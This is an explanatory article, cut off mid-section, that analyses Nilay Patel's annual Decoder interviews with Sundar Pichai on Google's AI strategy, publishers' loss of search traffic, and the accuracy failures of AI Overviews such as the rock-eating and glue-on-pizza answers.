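# Nilay Patel's Decoder interviews with Sundar Pichai on Google's AI strategy

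## What are the Decoder interviews, and what has Pichai said in them about Google's AI strategy?

Decoder is an interview podcast about how companies organise themselves and make decisions. Nilay Patel, editor-in-chief of the technology news site The Verge, has hosted it since 2020. Every May since 2023, he has interviewed Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google and its parent company Alphabet, just after Google I/O, Google's annual developer conference. The interviews start with Google's announcements that week, then turn to how the company makes decisions and how those decisions affect others, especially websites that depend on visitors from Google Search.

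### The search bargain and the products that changed it

For more than two decades, websites and Google have had an unwritten bargain. Sites let Google copy and index their pages for free, and Google sends them visitors, from whom they earn money through advertising, subscriptions or sales. The lack of a written agreement mattered when the education company Chegg and the publisher Penske Media sued Google over its AI-written search answers. Federal judge Amit Mehta dismissed their claims on 30 September 2026, according to *Penske Media Lawsuit Against Google for AI Search Summaries of Articles Dismissed* (Bryant, 2026). Mehta noted that the claims rested on an "expectation" and not on an agreement with Google, according to *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026).

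Patel has a stake in this dispute. Vox Media, which owned The Verge during all four Decoder interviews, was a member of a publishers' trade group that had called one of Google's AI products theft. Penske bought The Verge from Vox Media in June 2026 (Knapp, 2026, *Penske Acquires Remaining Vox Media Brands One Month After Murdoch*).

Three Google products come up repeatedly in the interviews. In May 2023 Google announced the Search Generative Experience, an opt-in test that put an AI-written answer with links above the ordinary results. In May 2024 it launched the feature to all US users as AI Overviews. AI Mode, open to all US users since May 2025, is a conversational form of search in which Google composes a whole page in reply to a question, sometimes with interactive charts. Introducing the 2025 interview, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on the next AI platform shift*, Patel explained that Google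 planned to "graduate" features from AI Mode into ordinary search over time.

Google Zero is Patel's own term for the point at which Google sends a website no visitors. In the introduction to the 2024 interview, The Verge's *Google's Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search and the future of the web*, Patel said he had been talking about the idea "a lot over the past year" and asking the heads of web and media companies what they would do if it happened. PPC Land (2026), a trade site for marketers, dates the term to May 2022 but gives no source. The phrase does not occur in Patel's interview with Pichai that month, so 2023 is the safer date.

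### The dates, and why Patel counts five

Patel and Pichai recorded the first Decoder interview the day after I/O in May 2023. They talked the day after the conference again in 2024, and *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on AI-powered search* (Culpepper, 2024) gives 20 May as the publication date. The Verge's 2025 video, *Google CEO Sundar Pichai on the future of search*, came out on 27 May, about a week after the recording.

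PPC Land gives 26 May as the recording date of the 2026 interview, but its own timeline lists that as the release date. In the transcript, the 19 May keynote happened "yesterday", so the recording almost certainly dates from 20 May.

The Verge's counts of these interviews also seem inconsistent. Patel introduced the 2025 interview as the third Decoder had done after I/O, but a year later The Verge described the next one as "our fifth year doing it". The difference is probably explained by a May 2022 interview that Patel and his colleague David Pierce did with Pichai after I/O on The Vergecast, the site's general news podcast (*Google CEO Sundar Pichai on Google I/O 2022*, The Verge, 2022). Counting that one, the 2026 interview was the fifth after I/O and the fourth on Decoder.

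The 2024 interview was mostly about AI Overviews and the web, and its arguments need to be discussed separately. The other three give a fairly continuous account of Google's AI strategy. In them, Pichai is most precise about how Google is organised and what it is building, and vaguer about who will pay for it and who might lose out.

### 2023: the answer to ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Microsoft put OpenAI's technology into its search engine, Bing, before Pichai first came on Decoder. ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce new text. Google researchers had invented the transformer, the design these models are based on, and Google had large language models of its own. But in the May 2022 conversation with The Verge, Pichai had described them as the future of AI and "not in production yet".

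Patel asked whether Google was now in danger, since new companies tend to rise and old ones to fade during a platform shift, a change in the basic technology through which people use computers. Pichai said he had felt that risk more with mobile phones, because Google had started on the web and had to work hard to adapt when people began to go straight to apps. By contrast, he said, Google had called itself "AI-first" for seven years, and most of its teams already understood how to use AI. "I feel we are AI native," he said in Decoder's *Google's Sundar Pichai talks Search, AI, and dancing with Microsoft*. A month later he made the same comparison with mobile to Bloomberg, as Pastis (2023) reported in Fortune.

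Patel then raised the criticism that OpenAI had started this shift and Google was reacting to it. Pichai answered that Google's work on transformers had helped drive the shift, and that what had changed was people's willingness to use systems with known gaps. He said Google had taken "some time to get it right" because so many people rely on its products at important moments. A hallucination (a statement that a model makes up and presents as fact) is unacceptable when someone searches for the Tylenol dose for a three-year-old, but someone who wants help with a poem can live with a mistake. For Search, Google was therefore grounding the model's answers in web pages that its ranking system had retrieved.

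This is a good reason for caution in Search, but a weaker explanation of why Google had no popular chatbot, since Pichai thought errors were tolerable in uses like the poem. He also told Decoder that work on the Search Generative Experience had begun "last year", which could mean before or after ChatGPT appeared. By 2026 his account had shifted. According to PPC Land's summary, he said Google had all the underlying technology but had not been organised to move fast enough. The two accounts are compatible, but in the later one he concedes much of Patel's point.

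Patel suggested that Google Search might be the mainframe and AI the personal computer, cheaper and worse at first but on its way to taking over. Pichai did not accept the comparison, because Search was itself changing. He said ordinary search, the new AI answers and Google's chatbot Bard were all growing side by side, so the situation felt far from "a zero-sum game". When Patel asked whether Google had "danced", as Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella had said he wanted it to, Pichai said the better search experience was the signal and everything else was noise.

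Pichai answered the question about Google's structure much more specifically. Google had just merged its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind, into Google DeepMind. Pichai said that a shortage of computing power had been holding the groups back, and that building more capable models meant pooling what each had. They had already begun working together on Gemini, Google's next model, before the merger. Google was also moving from research towards finished products, which required more testing and safety work. Pichai said that Jeff Dean, who had led Brain, had wanted for a while to be more of a chief scientist, and that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind was the natural person to lead the teams.

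Patel also asked whether Google would have to share revenue with publishers and musicians whose material trains AI systems. Pichai pointed to YouTube, which already pays rights holders, and talked about giving artists choice and control. He agreed that Google had a bigger responsibility here than a start-up, but he made no commitment about publishers.

### 2025: a platform that improves itself

Two years later, Patel found Google "in a very confident place". Pichai had told the I/O audience that AI was in a new phase of its platform shift, and Patel wanted to know what that meant. The mobile shift had been easy to describe because touchscreens, fast connections and portable processors made it possible to press a button and have a car arrive. Patel asked what the equivalent was for AI.

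Pichai answered that the internet had let anyone publish and phones had let anyone make video, and that AI would let people with no training build software. He thought AI was more profound than the earlier shifts because, he said, it was the only platform that could, over time, create things and improve itself. As evidence he cited AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which he said had gone from no knowledge of the game to beyond any human player within hours. But he said the models of May 2025 "aren't quite there" and that a user still needed to be a programmer to produce something polished.

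Patel pressed Pichai on whether any product could pay for Google's data centres. He said NotebookLM, a Google tool that answers questions about a user's documents and can turn them into a podcast, was great but would not. Pichai did not name a product that could. He said nobody looking at Gmail in 2004 could have foreseen the office software business that grew out of it, and that Google Cloud now brought in tens of billions of dollars. He added that Google had put more money into Waymo, its self-driving car company, when opinion of it was at its lowest. He also said AI would contribute to all of Google's businesses at once and that people would pay for assistants by subscription.

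The argument is reasonable, because a technology that makes Search, YouTube and Cloud each somewhat better may never show up as one new product. But Pichai picked his examples from bets that had succeeded, and they are little help in judging how large a bet is sensible. Google's bet has since grown, with planned capital spending of $175 billion to $185 billion for 2026, according to PPC Land.

When Patel asked how close computer glasses were to the mainstream, Pichai said that they would not match the smartphone within a year but that millions of people might be trying them. He said he would be shocked if he weren't wearing a pair at the next interview.

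The longest argument was about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks for a user, such as ordering food or booking a room. Hassabis had said that a web built for agents might not need to display pages. Patel asked why Uber, DoorDash or Airbnb would agree to this. Each wants a direct relationship with its customers, and an agent that picks the cheapest sandwich turns DoorDash into a "dumb pipe". Uber's chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, had told him that Uber would try it and, if it proved valuable, charge the agents a large fee.

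Pichai compared services working with AI agents to other business arrangements. A restaurant can serve diners, sell takeaway or do both, and it will organise itself differently for each. Brands sell through retailers because they benefit from it, and merchants accept credit cards, despite the cost, because cards bring them more business. He said he could imagine twenty ways for services and agents to work together, including a subscription paid by the user, with the agent's owner sharing the revenue with the services. He expected companies to adopt agents sooner than consumers, because a company's head of technology can refuse to buy software that does not connect to the company's other software.

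The credit card comparison is the most useful of these and shows where the disagreement lies. With cards, the merchant pays the intermediary, but Khosrowshahi wanted the intermediary to pay. A card also keeps the customer in the merchant's shop, whereas Patel worried that the customer would never see it. Pichai acknowledged that the analogy might not be perfect and that some of these conflicts would slow agents down, but he did not say which side would pay.

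Patel asked whether Pichai would ever adjust the search ranking for Donald Trump, who had complained about his results. Pichai said no, and added that nobody at Google could influence the ranking algorithm. Taken literally, that claim is too strong, because Google's engineers change the algorithm all the time. He then made the more defensible claim that Google responds to broad feedback with systematic changes and does not alter the ranking in individual cases.

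AI Mode writes an answer, and a company can steer such answers through the system prompt, standing instructions that users normally don't see. In a follow-up, Patel said that changes to the system prompt had dramatically altered the answers of Grok, a rival chatbot, and asked whether Google would make such changes under political pressure. Pichai replied that ranking was "sacrosanct". His reply covers the choice of pages an AI answer draws on, but not the system prompt, which Patel had asked about.

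Patel also asked about government health pages that Google had long ranked highly and that had changed under the Trump administration. Pichai said that Google relies on signals to assess authority, much as citations are used for academic papers, and does not judge individual pages itself. He declined to comment on the legal process in the antitrust case, in which the government wanted Google to sell its Chrome browser, and said only that Google would keep investing whatever happened.

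### 2026: one model under everything

In the 2026 interview, Pichai returned to the reorganisation and discussed it in more detail. According to PPC Land, he said that people had taken up AI faster than Google had expected, and that the company could no longer build AI features product by product. He compared the merger of Brain and DeepMind to combining Stanford and MIT into one department. Google had put Amin Vahdat in charge of a central infrastructure team and made Koray Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect, to apply the technology across the company. Elizabeth Reid took charge of Search, which several people had run jointly. Pichai held a weekly review that every AI product had to pass through before release. He reasoned that the speed of decisions usually matters more than the content of any one of them.

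As a result, all of Google's products share a common layer, the Gemini family of models. Pichai's example was Personal Intelligence, which lets the AI draw on a user's email, photos, and search and YouTube history. Google built it once and can use it in many places. Google also reuses its agent technology. Gemini Spark, an agent announced at I/O 2026, works in the background even when the user's device is closed, and connects to Gmail, Calendar, and outside services such as OpenTable and Instacart. It uses the same underlying technology as Antigravity, Google's tool for programmers. Pichai said that some Google engineers now spend their time directing teams of agents.

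Patel asked why the search box, Spark and Canvas (a feature that can write small pieces of custom software) were not one product. Pichai agreed that they would converge, because users should not have to think about where a task runs. This matters to anyone who depends on search, since an agent that finishes a task gives its user less reason to visit a website. He was less direct when Patel asked whether YouTube creators should be able to keep their work out of AI training. Pichai referred to an existing opt-out, Google-Extended, and to continuing talks with publishers.

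Patel also asked whether better marketing could close the gap between Google's user satisfaction figures and opinion polls showing public unease about AI. Pichai said no. He thought it made sense for people to be anxious when they hear that AI may take their jobs and that data centres may raise their energy bills. "I don't think humans are evolved for processing this much change," he said in a passage quoted by PPC Land. He mentioned SynthID, Google's watermark for AI-made content, and a pledge on electricity costs that Google had signed with other companies, but did not present either as a solution.

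The last big subject was artificial general intelligence, or AGI. Hassabis had closed the I/O keynote by saying that people would look back on this time as "the foothills of the singularity", the point at which humans can no longer control or predict AI progress. Pichai said that he and Hassabis both define AGI as a system that can do the wide range of mental tasks a person can do, at a comparable level, and that Google was working on a public definition. He would not name a year for AGI, but said that in three years systems would be so powerful that it would not matter whether anyone called them AGI. The "three to five years" window that PPC Land attributes to him came from Patel's question.

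Patel asked whether large language models could get that far. Pichai saw no reason to expect progress to level off. He likened the transformer to the von Neumann architecture, the basic design of computers since the 1940s, which has survived while everything running on it has changed. He thought the models still lacked the ability to make truly new scientific discoveries without a person's prompting.

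## What did Pichai claim in May 2024, and how well did he defend it?

When Patel and Pichai spoke in May 2024, Google planned to bring AI Overviews to more than a billion people by the end of the year. Pichai mainly argued that AI answers would be good for websites as well as for people who search, because readers would use them as a starting point and go on to other pages. Patel doubted this and brought examples, some on his phone. In his introduction, which Culpepper reproduces, Patel wrote that he had never seen Pichai so "fired up".

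### "The web is dead"

Patel started with publishers' reactions. Danielle Coffey, head of the News/Media Alliance, had told CNN that the change would be "catastrophic to our traffic", and another media executive had sent Patel a newsletter that called it a "death blow". Pichai said these reactions did not surprise him, but he had heard similar predictions before. In 2010, headlines declared the web dead. When people moved from desktop computers to phones, publishers wondered who would read anything on such a small screen. Featured snippets raised the same worries in 2014.

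Pichai was also optimistic because he thought human curiosity was "boundless". In his view, an answer that gives some context leads people to further questions, and those lead to other sites, so search is not a zero-sum game. He accepted that some people leave once they have a quick answer, but said that people engaged more overall and that links inside AI Overviews had higher click-through rates than links outside them. A higher click-through rate does not necessarily mean more visits in total.

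Google's history partly supports Pichai. The Columbia Journalism Review noted a few days later that the plain list of links had been losing importance for years, as Google added advertisements, information boxes and links to its own products. It argued that AI answers continued this pattern and in that sense were not a totally new threat. Google was also still the web's biggest source of visitors after these changes, as Patel himself said.

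But the earlier changes left the main reason for clicking in place. People searching on a phone still got a list of links and usually had to open one. A featured snippet could answer a simple question, but it quoted a single page, so anyone who wanted a comparison had to look further. An AI Overview can make that comparison by combining several pages into one answer. According to CJR, Google's head of search, Liz Reid, had told Wired that AI answers were for complex queries and would not appear when a link to a specific website was enough. Complex queries used to take several visits. Pichai may still have been right that a good answer makes people want to read more, but what happened with phones is weak evidence for it.

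### HouseFresh, Retro Dodo and the restaurant next door

Patel then named two small sites that said they had lost most of their visitors from Google. One was HouseFresh, which reviews air purifiers. Owen (2024) described it for Nieman Lab as an ad-free site that buys the purifiers itself, tests them with incense sticks and earns a commission when readers buy one. The other was Retro Dodo, which covers old video games and the handheld consoles that play them.

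Shortly before the interview, HouseFresh (2024) reported that its daily visitors from Google had fallen from 4,000 in October 2023 to 200. It blamed a 91% loss of search traffic on Google's core update of March 2024, a broad revision of the ranking system. Its guide had ranked second for "best budget air purifiers" since May 2023, but by the time of the post it was below sponsored posts, lists from big media sites, Quora advice from 2016, and 64 Google Shopping listings. In *Google Is Killing Retro Dodo & Other Independent Sites*, Retro Dodo's founder, Saltalamacchia, reported an 85% fall in search traffic and revenue since an update in September 2023 and said the business was out of cash.

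Patel asked whether it was right that people who cared enough about a subject to build a website were being hurt the most. Pichai would not discuss individual sites. He said users were "voting with their feet", and that it wasn't clear to him that there was a uniform trend. He compared the complaints to those of a restaurant owner who has fewer customers and concludes that people have stopped eating, when a new restaurant next door may be doing very well. He said Google had sent more traffic to the web over the past decade and had sometimes changed its ranking to favour smaller sites. He also said some of those who complained most were "aggregators in the middle", and asked whether a visit should go to a restaurant's own website or to someone writing about restaurants.

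Pichai had a point about anecdotes. Two cases cannot show what is happening to small sites in general, because site owners are much more likely to post about losing visitors than about gaining them. Later examples have the same weakness. The Star's *Google AI search shift leaves website makers feeling 'betrayed'* (2025) reports that Morgan McBride, who runs the home improvement site Charleston Crafted, posed for a Google advertisement about how the company had helped her family's business. By the time it ran about a month later, her traffic from Google had fallen by more than 70%.

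However, Patel had asked who was losing out, and the total that Pichai preferred could not show that either. Suppose ten sites each get 4,000 visits a day from Google. If nine of them fall to 200 and the tenth rises to 38,200, the total is still 40,000. A total can show whether Google is sending fewer people to the web, but identifying who is losing out requires figures broken down by the size and type of site. Google has the data to produce that breakdown, but Pichai didn't provide it, and he gave no number for the total.

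Barry Schwartz also pointed out a problem with Patel's examples the day after the interview came out, in Search Engine Roundtable's *Google's Sundar Pichai On AI Overviews Killing Web, Smaller Publishers* (2024). He wrote that core updates had hurt these sites, not AI Overviews. The dates support him, because both sites lost their traffic while AI answers were still an opt-in test. The examples are therefore poor evidence of how AI Overviews affect websites.

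Even with that correction, the restaurant analogy doesn't hold. Google is more like whoever puts up the road signs than the restaurant next door, because it decides which sites people see, and users can't vote for pages they aren't shown. The remark about aggregators also doesn't explain why HouseFresh lost out, since the big magazines that replaced it were writing about other companies' products too.

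Later events also suggest that Google's choices mattered more than changing tastes. Google's *What to know about our August 2024 core update* (2024) said the company had taken creators' feedback into account and wanted to connect people with useful small and independent sites. Within days, HouseFresh's managing editor, Gisele Navarro, reported in posts quoted by Search Engine Roundtable that visitors were returning to her site and others like it. HouseFresh had redesigned the site and removed some pages, but its founder, Danny Ashton, later wrote in a comment under its post that he doubted this explained the recovery. He mostly credited changes at Google after Navarro had described the site's testing to Google engineers. If he is right, HouseFresh had not lost its readers to better reviews. But the episode partly supports Pichai, who had told Patel that Google listens to complaints.

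By late August, the search consultant Glenn Gabe had seen signs of recovery at only 73 of the almost 400 sites he was tracking after the September 2023 update hit them, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google August Core Update Helpful Content Surge Charts* (2024). In Search Engine Land's *From retro gaming glory to fighting Google*, Saltalamacchia said he had tried almost everything without success. Danny Sullivan, then Google's liaison to website owners, had told him that the site was great and that he could see nothing wrong with it.

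Ranking also became harder to separate from AI. According to MediaPost, creators who attended a Google summit later in 2024 said the company told them their traffic would not return to September 2023 levels because AI was changing search.

Patel also asked how Google would cope with a web full of AI-written pages, and described a marketer who had copied the structure of a competitor's site, used AI to write matching pages, and taken some of its traffic. Pichai agreed that users did not want mass-produced content that added no value, and was confident that Google would be better than others at filtering it out. He said the search quality team had spent the past year preparing its ranking systems to recognise good content, and that he personally valued independent sources and "more authentic voices". But HouseFresh and Retro Dodo had disappeared from the top results during that year.

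### The missing click data

Nobody outside Google could check the claim about higher click-through rates, so Patel asked whether Google would publish the data. Pichai replied that Google relies on a healthy web. If site owners saw no value coming back, he said, "I think we'll pay a price." He said this gave Google the right incentives and that the company was committed "at an aggregate level to do the right thing".

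Google has a long-term interest in websites surviving, because AI Overviews summarise pages that other people write. If those people stop, there will be less worth summarising. Pichai had made the same point earlier when he called the relationship "symbiotic".

But this incentive is slow and weak when it comes to small sites. A site that leaves Google loses most of its visitors at once, but Google has millions of others and would be hurt only if many good sites closed or left. By then it would be too late for the ones that had closed. Publishers that move off the web may still depend on Google. HouseFresh put more effort into YouTube, which Google owns, and found that its reviews could rank in Google again as videos. Saltalamacchia expects other creators to move to YouTube too.

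An incentive to treat websites well is not evidence that Google was doing so. If AI Overviews were sending people to more sites, Google could easily have calmed publishers by releasing the figures.

Patel then asked, more narrowly, whether Pichai would commit to separating clicks from AI Overviews, featured snippets and ordinary links in Search Console, Google's free tool for site owners. The tool did not distinguish between them. Pichai said this was a question for the Search team, which had thought about it more deeply than he had. He said Google wanted to give site owners more visibility into this, but the more it specified, the more people would design their pages around it. He wasn't sure what the right answer was.

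The risk is real, because website owners have spent decades adjusting pages to suit Google's ranking, often at readers' expense. If they knew which pages earned clicks from AI Overviews, some would write for the AI system. But Patel wanted a count of clicks after the fact, not an explanation of how Google chooses its sources, and Search Console already gave site owners a combined count. The objection is even weaker against his first request, because one figure for all websites would not show an individual site which pages to copy. After Pichai's 2026 interview with Patel, Search Engine Journal wrote that Google still had not released the traffic data publishers would need to verify its claims.

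### Payment and consent

Patel said the old bargain between websites and Google had supported a kind of fair use argument. US copyright law's fair use doctrine allows some uses of a work without permission. Courts consider, among other things, whether the new use is transformative, meaning it adds something with a different purpose, and whether it harms the market for the original. Patel asked if Google should now pay for more of the material behind its AI answers.

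Pichai first disputed the premise, saying that Search had not been just ten blue links for many years. He thought there was a case for fair use when the use was "beneficial" and "transformative", but added that Google already had licensing deals with publishers and would look for partnerships where data brought "dedicated incremental value to our models".

This position is coherent, but it bases payment on how useful the material is to Google and leaves out what the publisher loses. It also favours large collections. Saltalamacchia had complained that Google was paying the discussion site Reddit $60 million a year for access to its posts, partly to train AI, while sites like his got nothing. Pichai did not say where fair use would end and payment would begin.

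Patel then asked how Pichai had felt about news reports that OpenAI had trained Sora, its video generator, on YouTube videos. Pichai said that Google did not know the details, but that YouTube had terms and conditions and Google expected people who build products to follow them. When Patel asked, he agreed that breaking them would have been inappropriate. Patel pointed out that most people who publish online have no such terms and no team of licensing professionals, and asked whether Pichai understood that they might feel about AI companies as he had felt about OpenAI. "Absolutely," Pichai said, adding that he was "very empathetic".

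Pichai's answers can be consistent. Breaking a website's terms is a contract issue and fair use is a copyright issue, so Google could object to the first and rely on the second. But Patel was asking about power, because YouTube can threaten to sue a company that ignores its terms, while the owner of a small gaming site usually can't afford to sue.

Patel pressed the point by comparing Search with YouTube. He said that when Universal Music was angry about AI on YouTube, YouTube built tools and wrote principles for how it would use AI, but that Google did not react the same way when websites were angry about AI in Search. Pichai said this was "so far from reality". He said Google had spent a year testing the Search Generative Experience and had repeatedly chosen designs that would send more traffic to websites. He added that the platforms that treat creators best will win in the long run.

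YouTube shows that Google can share money with creators when its business depends on them. Pichai described no equivalent payment for websites. Websites may get less because a single site has little to bargain with, whereas a record company can withhold music that YouTube needs.

Patel's best example was a search for "JetBlue Mint Lounge SFO" by Dave Lee, a Bloomberg journalist. Patel showed Pichai screenshots of the AI Overview and the website it came from. Patel said the answer was "almost the same sentence" as the source, so the AI Overview was the better experience and there was no reason to open the page. Pichai replied that Google handles billions of queries and anyone can find one it could have handled better. He said that in many cases the summary clearly adds value and shows people things they had not thought of.

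The example weakens Pichai's economic argument. He had said that AI Overviews give people context that makes them want to read on, but this one added no context and left nothing more to read. The example is less useful as evidence of copyright infringement, because copyright does not protect facts, there are only so many ways to state a fact in a sentence, and a featured snippet would have repeated the same words.

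### Accuracy and the film camera

At I/O, Google had shown someone filming a broken film camera and asking Search how to fix it. The answer highlighted in the video was to open the back of the camera and jiggle it. Patel pointed out that this would ruin the film. Pichai said the team had consulted several experts while making the video, and that they had all thought the answer was fine. He said it could make sense if the pictures weren't valuable and the owner didn't want to break the camera. But he agreed that you wouldn't normally want to expose the film outside a darkroom.

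Pichai's defence works only for someone who already knows that light destroys undeveloped film, and that person is less likely to need the answer. The experts' approval is more worrying than the mistake, because Google had chosen this example to show off the product and had people check it beforehand. It cannot have people check the answers to billions of ordinary searches.

Later, Patel noted that AI products came with a warning to check their answers, and suggested that they would be ready when they no longer needed one. Pichai acknowledged that hallucination was "still an unsolved problem" and in some ways "an inherent feature" of language models, because it is also what makes them creative. He said that Google's measures of factual accuracy were improving every year, but did not promise a solution. He had already told the CBS journalist Scott Pelley in April 2023 that nobody in the field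 had solved hallucination and that whether anyone could was a matter of "intense debate", as Fortune (2023) reported.

Pichai's best argument was grounding, which he had also relied on in 2023. He argued that a language model on its own may not be the best way to get facts right, but that in Search it can draw on an engine Google has spent 25 years improving. Links also give readers a way to check the result. He compared this to Google Lens, which identifies objects in photographs. Lens made many mistakes at first, and Google limited where it appeared until it improved.

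Grounding should reduce invented answers, but it can't make a bad source reliable or guarantee that the model will interpret a good one correctly. Within days, AI Overviews were recommending glue on pizza. Checking the links also takes effort, and people have less reason to do it when an answer looks complete and sounds confident. Google was less cautious with AI Overviews than it had been with Lens, releasing them to everyone in the country while Pichai was still describing hallucination as unsolved.

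### Reactions to the interview

Much of the best-known criticism from that month was about AI Overviews, not what Pichai told Patel. The newsletter Platformer had criticised the feature at its launch. According to CJR, Kevin Roose argued in the New York Times that the legwork Google wanted to take out of searching "pays for a lot of journalism". Raptive, which provides services to thousands of websites, estimated that some could lose up to two-thirds of their traffic from Google.

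Critics of the interview mostly accused Pichai of avoiding questions. Danny Goodwin, in Search Engine Land's *Google CEO is 'empathetic' to content creators Search has wiped out*, wrote that Pichai had "completely avoided" both requests for data. Near Media's *SGE Drives Traffic, Gen-Local Search, Google CEO Evasions* called the interview the toughest Pichai had given in recent memory and found him friendly but often evasive. *Google CEO Sundar Pichai just gave the most evasive interview*, from The Decoder, an AI news site unrelated to the podcast, said that he had answered every question without giving any answers.

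That last verdict is too harsh. Pichai admitted that hallucination was unsolved, that some people read an AI answer and leave, and that it would have been wrong for OpenAI to break YouTube's terms. The criticism is fair on data and payment, where Patel asked for commitments and Pichai offered general principles.

During the interview, Patel accused Pichai of subtly criticizing OpenAI whenever he mentioned "others", which Pichai denied. Patel later decided that Pichai had also meant Meta, which had openly stopped trying to send people to news sites, and he wished he had asked about it.

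## Why did AI Overviews give absurd answers days later, and how accurate are they now?

On 23 May, three days after the 2024 interview came out, the technology blogger John Gruber (2024) quoted an AI Overview for the search "how many rocks should i eat". According to the overview, geologists at UC Berkeley recommended eating at least one small rock a day for the minerals and vitamins. Roytburg (2024) reported in *The 'Google bombing' 2000s trend is back* that another AI Overview suggested people whose cheese kept sliding off their pizza "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce".

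Google accepted that both answers were real. A spokesperson called them "isolated examples" in the BBC's *Glue pizza and eat rocks*, and on 30 May Google's head of search, Liz Reid, explained them on Google's blog. She also said that people had shared many faked screenshots, including some about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression. Live Science's *Google's AI tells users to add glue to their pizza* repeated one in which Google appeared to suggest suicide to a depressed user, and WDEF's *Google AI Summaries Lead To Bizarre Results* repeated one that recommended two or three cigarettes a day during pregnancy.

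Reid said those answers had never appeared, and encouraged anyone who saw such a screenshot to try the search themselves. This is a weak test because Google can generate a different answer each time someone runs the same search. Only Google has the records to settle the question. Reid's post also didn't explain some of the reported answers. According to the BBC, a reporter asked Google whether gasoline would cook spaghetti faster. Google answered no, then gave a recipe for a spicy spaghetti dish made with gasoline.

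### How Google makes an AI Overview

Google has not published the full design of AI Overviews, but the outline is known. Google first decides whether a query should get an AI Overview. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026), Google says it shows one when it has high confidence in the answer and the answer adds something to the ordinary results. This step fails when Google treats a nonsensical question as sincere.

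Google's ranking systems then look for relevant pages in its index of the web. They can pick bad pages, especially when there is a data void, where the web has little or no reliable material on the question, and they can also pick jokes. The glue advice came from a forum, and Domus' *How's Google's AI-powered search, Overviews, performing?* (2024) traced it to an ironic thread on Reddit.

Next, a version of Gemini customised for Search writes a summary. It probably bases this on the retrieved pages, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation, according to MIT Technology Review's *Why Google's AI Overviews gets things wrong*. But it can misread the pages. One AI Overview called Barack Obama a Muslim because of an academic text titled *Barack Hussein Obama: America's First Muslim President?* The text debunked the claim, as Domus noted.

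Finally, Google attaches links, though the answer may not always come from the linked pages. Rich Sanger, a search consultant quoted by Search Engine Roundtable, pointed to a Google patent in which the model sometimes writes an answer from its training and looks for sources afterwards. The patent doesn't prove that Google uses this method, but later evidence makes Sanger's suspicion more plausible.

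### One small rock per day

Reid said that practically nobody had asked how many rocks to eat before the screenshots spread, and that few websites had covered the question seriously. The satirical newspaper The Onion had published an article about it, which the geological software company ResFrac reposted in 2021 because the photograph showed one of the company's advisers. ResFrac's *Geologists Recommend Eating At Least One Small Rock Per Day* (2021) jokingly suggests hiding loose rocks in peanut butter or ice cream. In May 2024 the company added a note welcoming its "AI visitors".

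The model summarised the recommendation from a page that Google linked to, rather than making it up. The mistakes came earlier, when Google decided to answer the question and then retrieved satire from what looked like a serious company's website.

A data void explains only part of the error. The answer Gruber quoted also included a warning that "some say" eating pebbles regularly is a bad idea because they can get stuck in the large intestine. So the system had the right information, from a page or from its training, but presented it as a minority opinion.

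One Foot Tsunami's *Warning* (2024) noted that Google's ordinary results apparently included the same joke about eating rocks, but with The Onion clearly listed as the source. The AI Overview presented the joke as plain advice and removed The Onion's name, the most useful clue that it was satire.

This weakens Pichai's defence of grounding, which relied on the quality of Google's ranking and works best for questions that many reliable pages answer.

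AI Overviews also draw on websites outside Google's top results. Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 AI Overviews in March and April 2026 and found that about 30% of the websites cited did not appear on the first page of ordinary results. These sites were slightly more credible on average than the cited sites that did appear there, so using them isn't necessarily bad for accuracy. But it means Google's ranking record is only indirect evidence for the quality of AI Overviews.

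Grounding later failed in another way with the glue answer. According to Roytburg, The Verge found in June 2024 that asking how much glue to put on pizza still produced the same advice, now with a link to a Business Insider article about the original mistake. Fortune reporters then tried similar searches and got no AI Overview, possibly because Google had blocked those searches.

### Reid's explanation

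Reid argued that AI Overviews generally don't hallucinate the way other language models do, because Google built them to show only information backed by top web results. She blamed the errors on misread queries, misread language on web pages, and a lack of good information. She also said some people had typed nonsensical searches, apparently to produce errors.

That explanation fits the answer about eating rocks better than the one about glue. Few people wonder how many rocks to eat, but cheese that won't stick to pizza is an ordinary cooking problem.

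Reid said Google had made more than a dozen technical changes. It had become better at detecting nonsensical queries, reduced its use of satire, and limited user-generated content in answers where it could be misleading. It had also restricted AI Overviews for queries where they weren't helping and added protections for health. These changes match the causes she named, and several of them reduce the number of questions AI Overviews answer. The marketing company BrightEdge estimated that the share of searches with an AI Overview had fallen from 84% to 15%. Google disputed this and told Roytburg that BrightEdge's searches were not representative.

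404 Media's *Behind the Blog* called the post "damage control" that blamed users and the media and made huge claims without evidence. The complaint about evidence is fair. Reid wrote that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets in Google's tests, but she didn't publish the accuracy rate or the method.

Matching featured snippets is also a modest standard. The fact-checking organisation Full Fact had found snippets that praised eating glass as a way to lose weight and a source of silicon. In *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets*, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) compared the two features using 1,508 real queries about pregnancy and baby care. When both appeared on the same page, they were inconsistent in 33% of cases. This doesn't disprove Reid's claim, because two systems can have the same error rate and make different mistakes, but it suggests that at least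 one of them is often wrong or incomplete.

### One in 7 million

Reid wrote in the post that Google had found content policy violations on fewer than one in every 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. Reid described violations as content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise against the rules.

A year later, Patel asked Pichai whether Google would have to take more responsibility for its results as it wrote more of the answers itself. Pichai said that people had been "adversarially querying to find errors" after the 2024 launch, and that "the error rate was one in 7 million for adversarial queries".

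This changes the statistic in two ways. Reid had counted policy violations, not errors, and had compared them with all unique queries that produced an AI Overview, not just those from people trying to break it. An answer that gives the wrong year for a museum's opening is a factual error, but it isn't harmful or obscene, so it doesn't violate a content policy.

Suppose Google shows 7 million AI Overviews, each for a different query. If 70,000 contain a factual error and one violates a content policy, the error rate is one in 100, while the policy violation rate is one in 7 million. Reid's figure is therefore almost useless for judging accuracy, and Pichai was wrong to call it an error rate.

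### How often the answers are wrong

Measuring accuracy requires separating false answers from answers that the linked pages don't support. The advice to eat rocks was false even though its source supported it. An answer can also be true but unsupported, so readers can't confirm it from the links.

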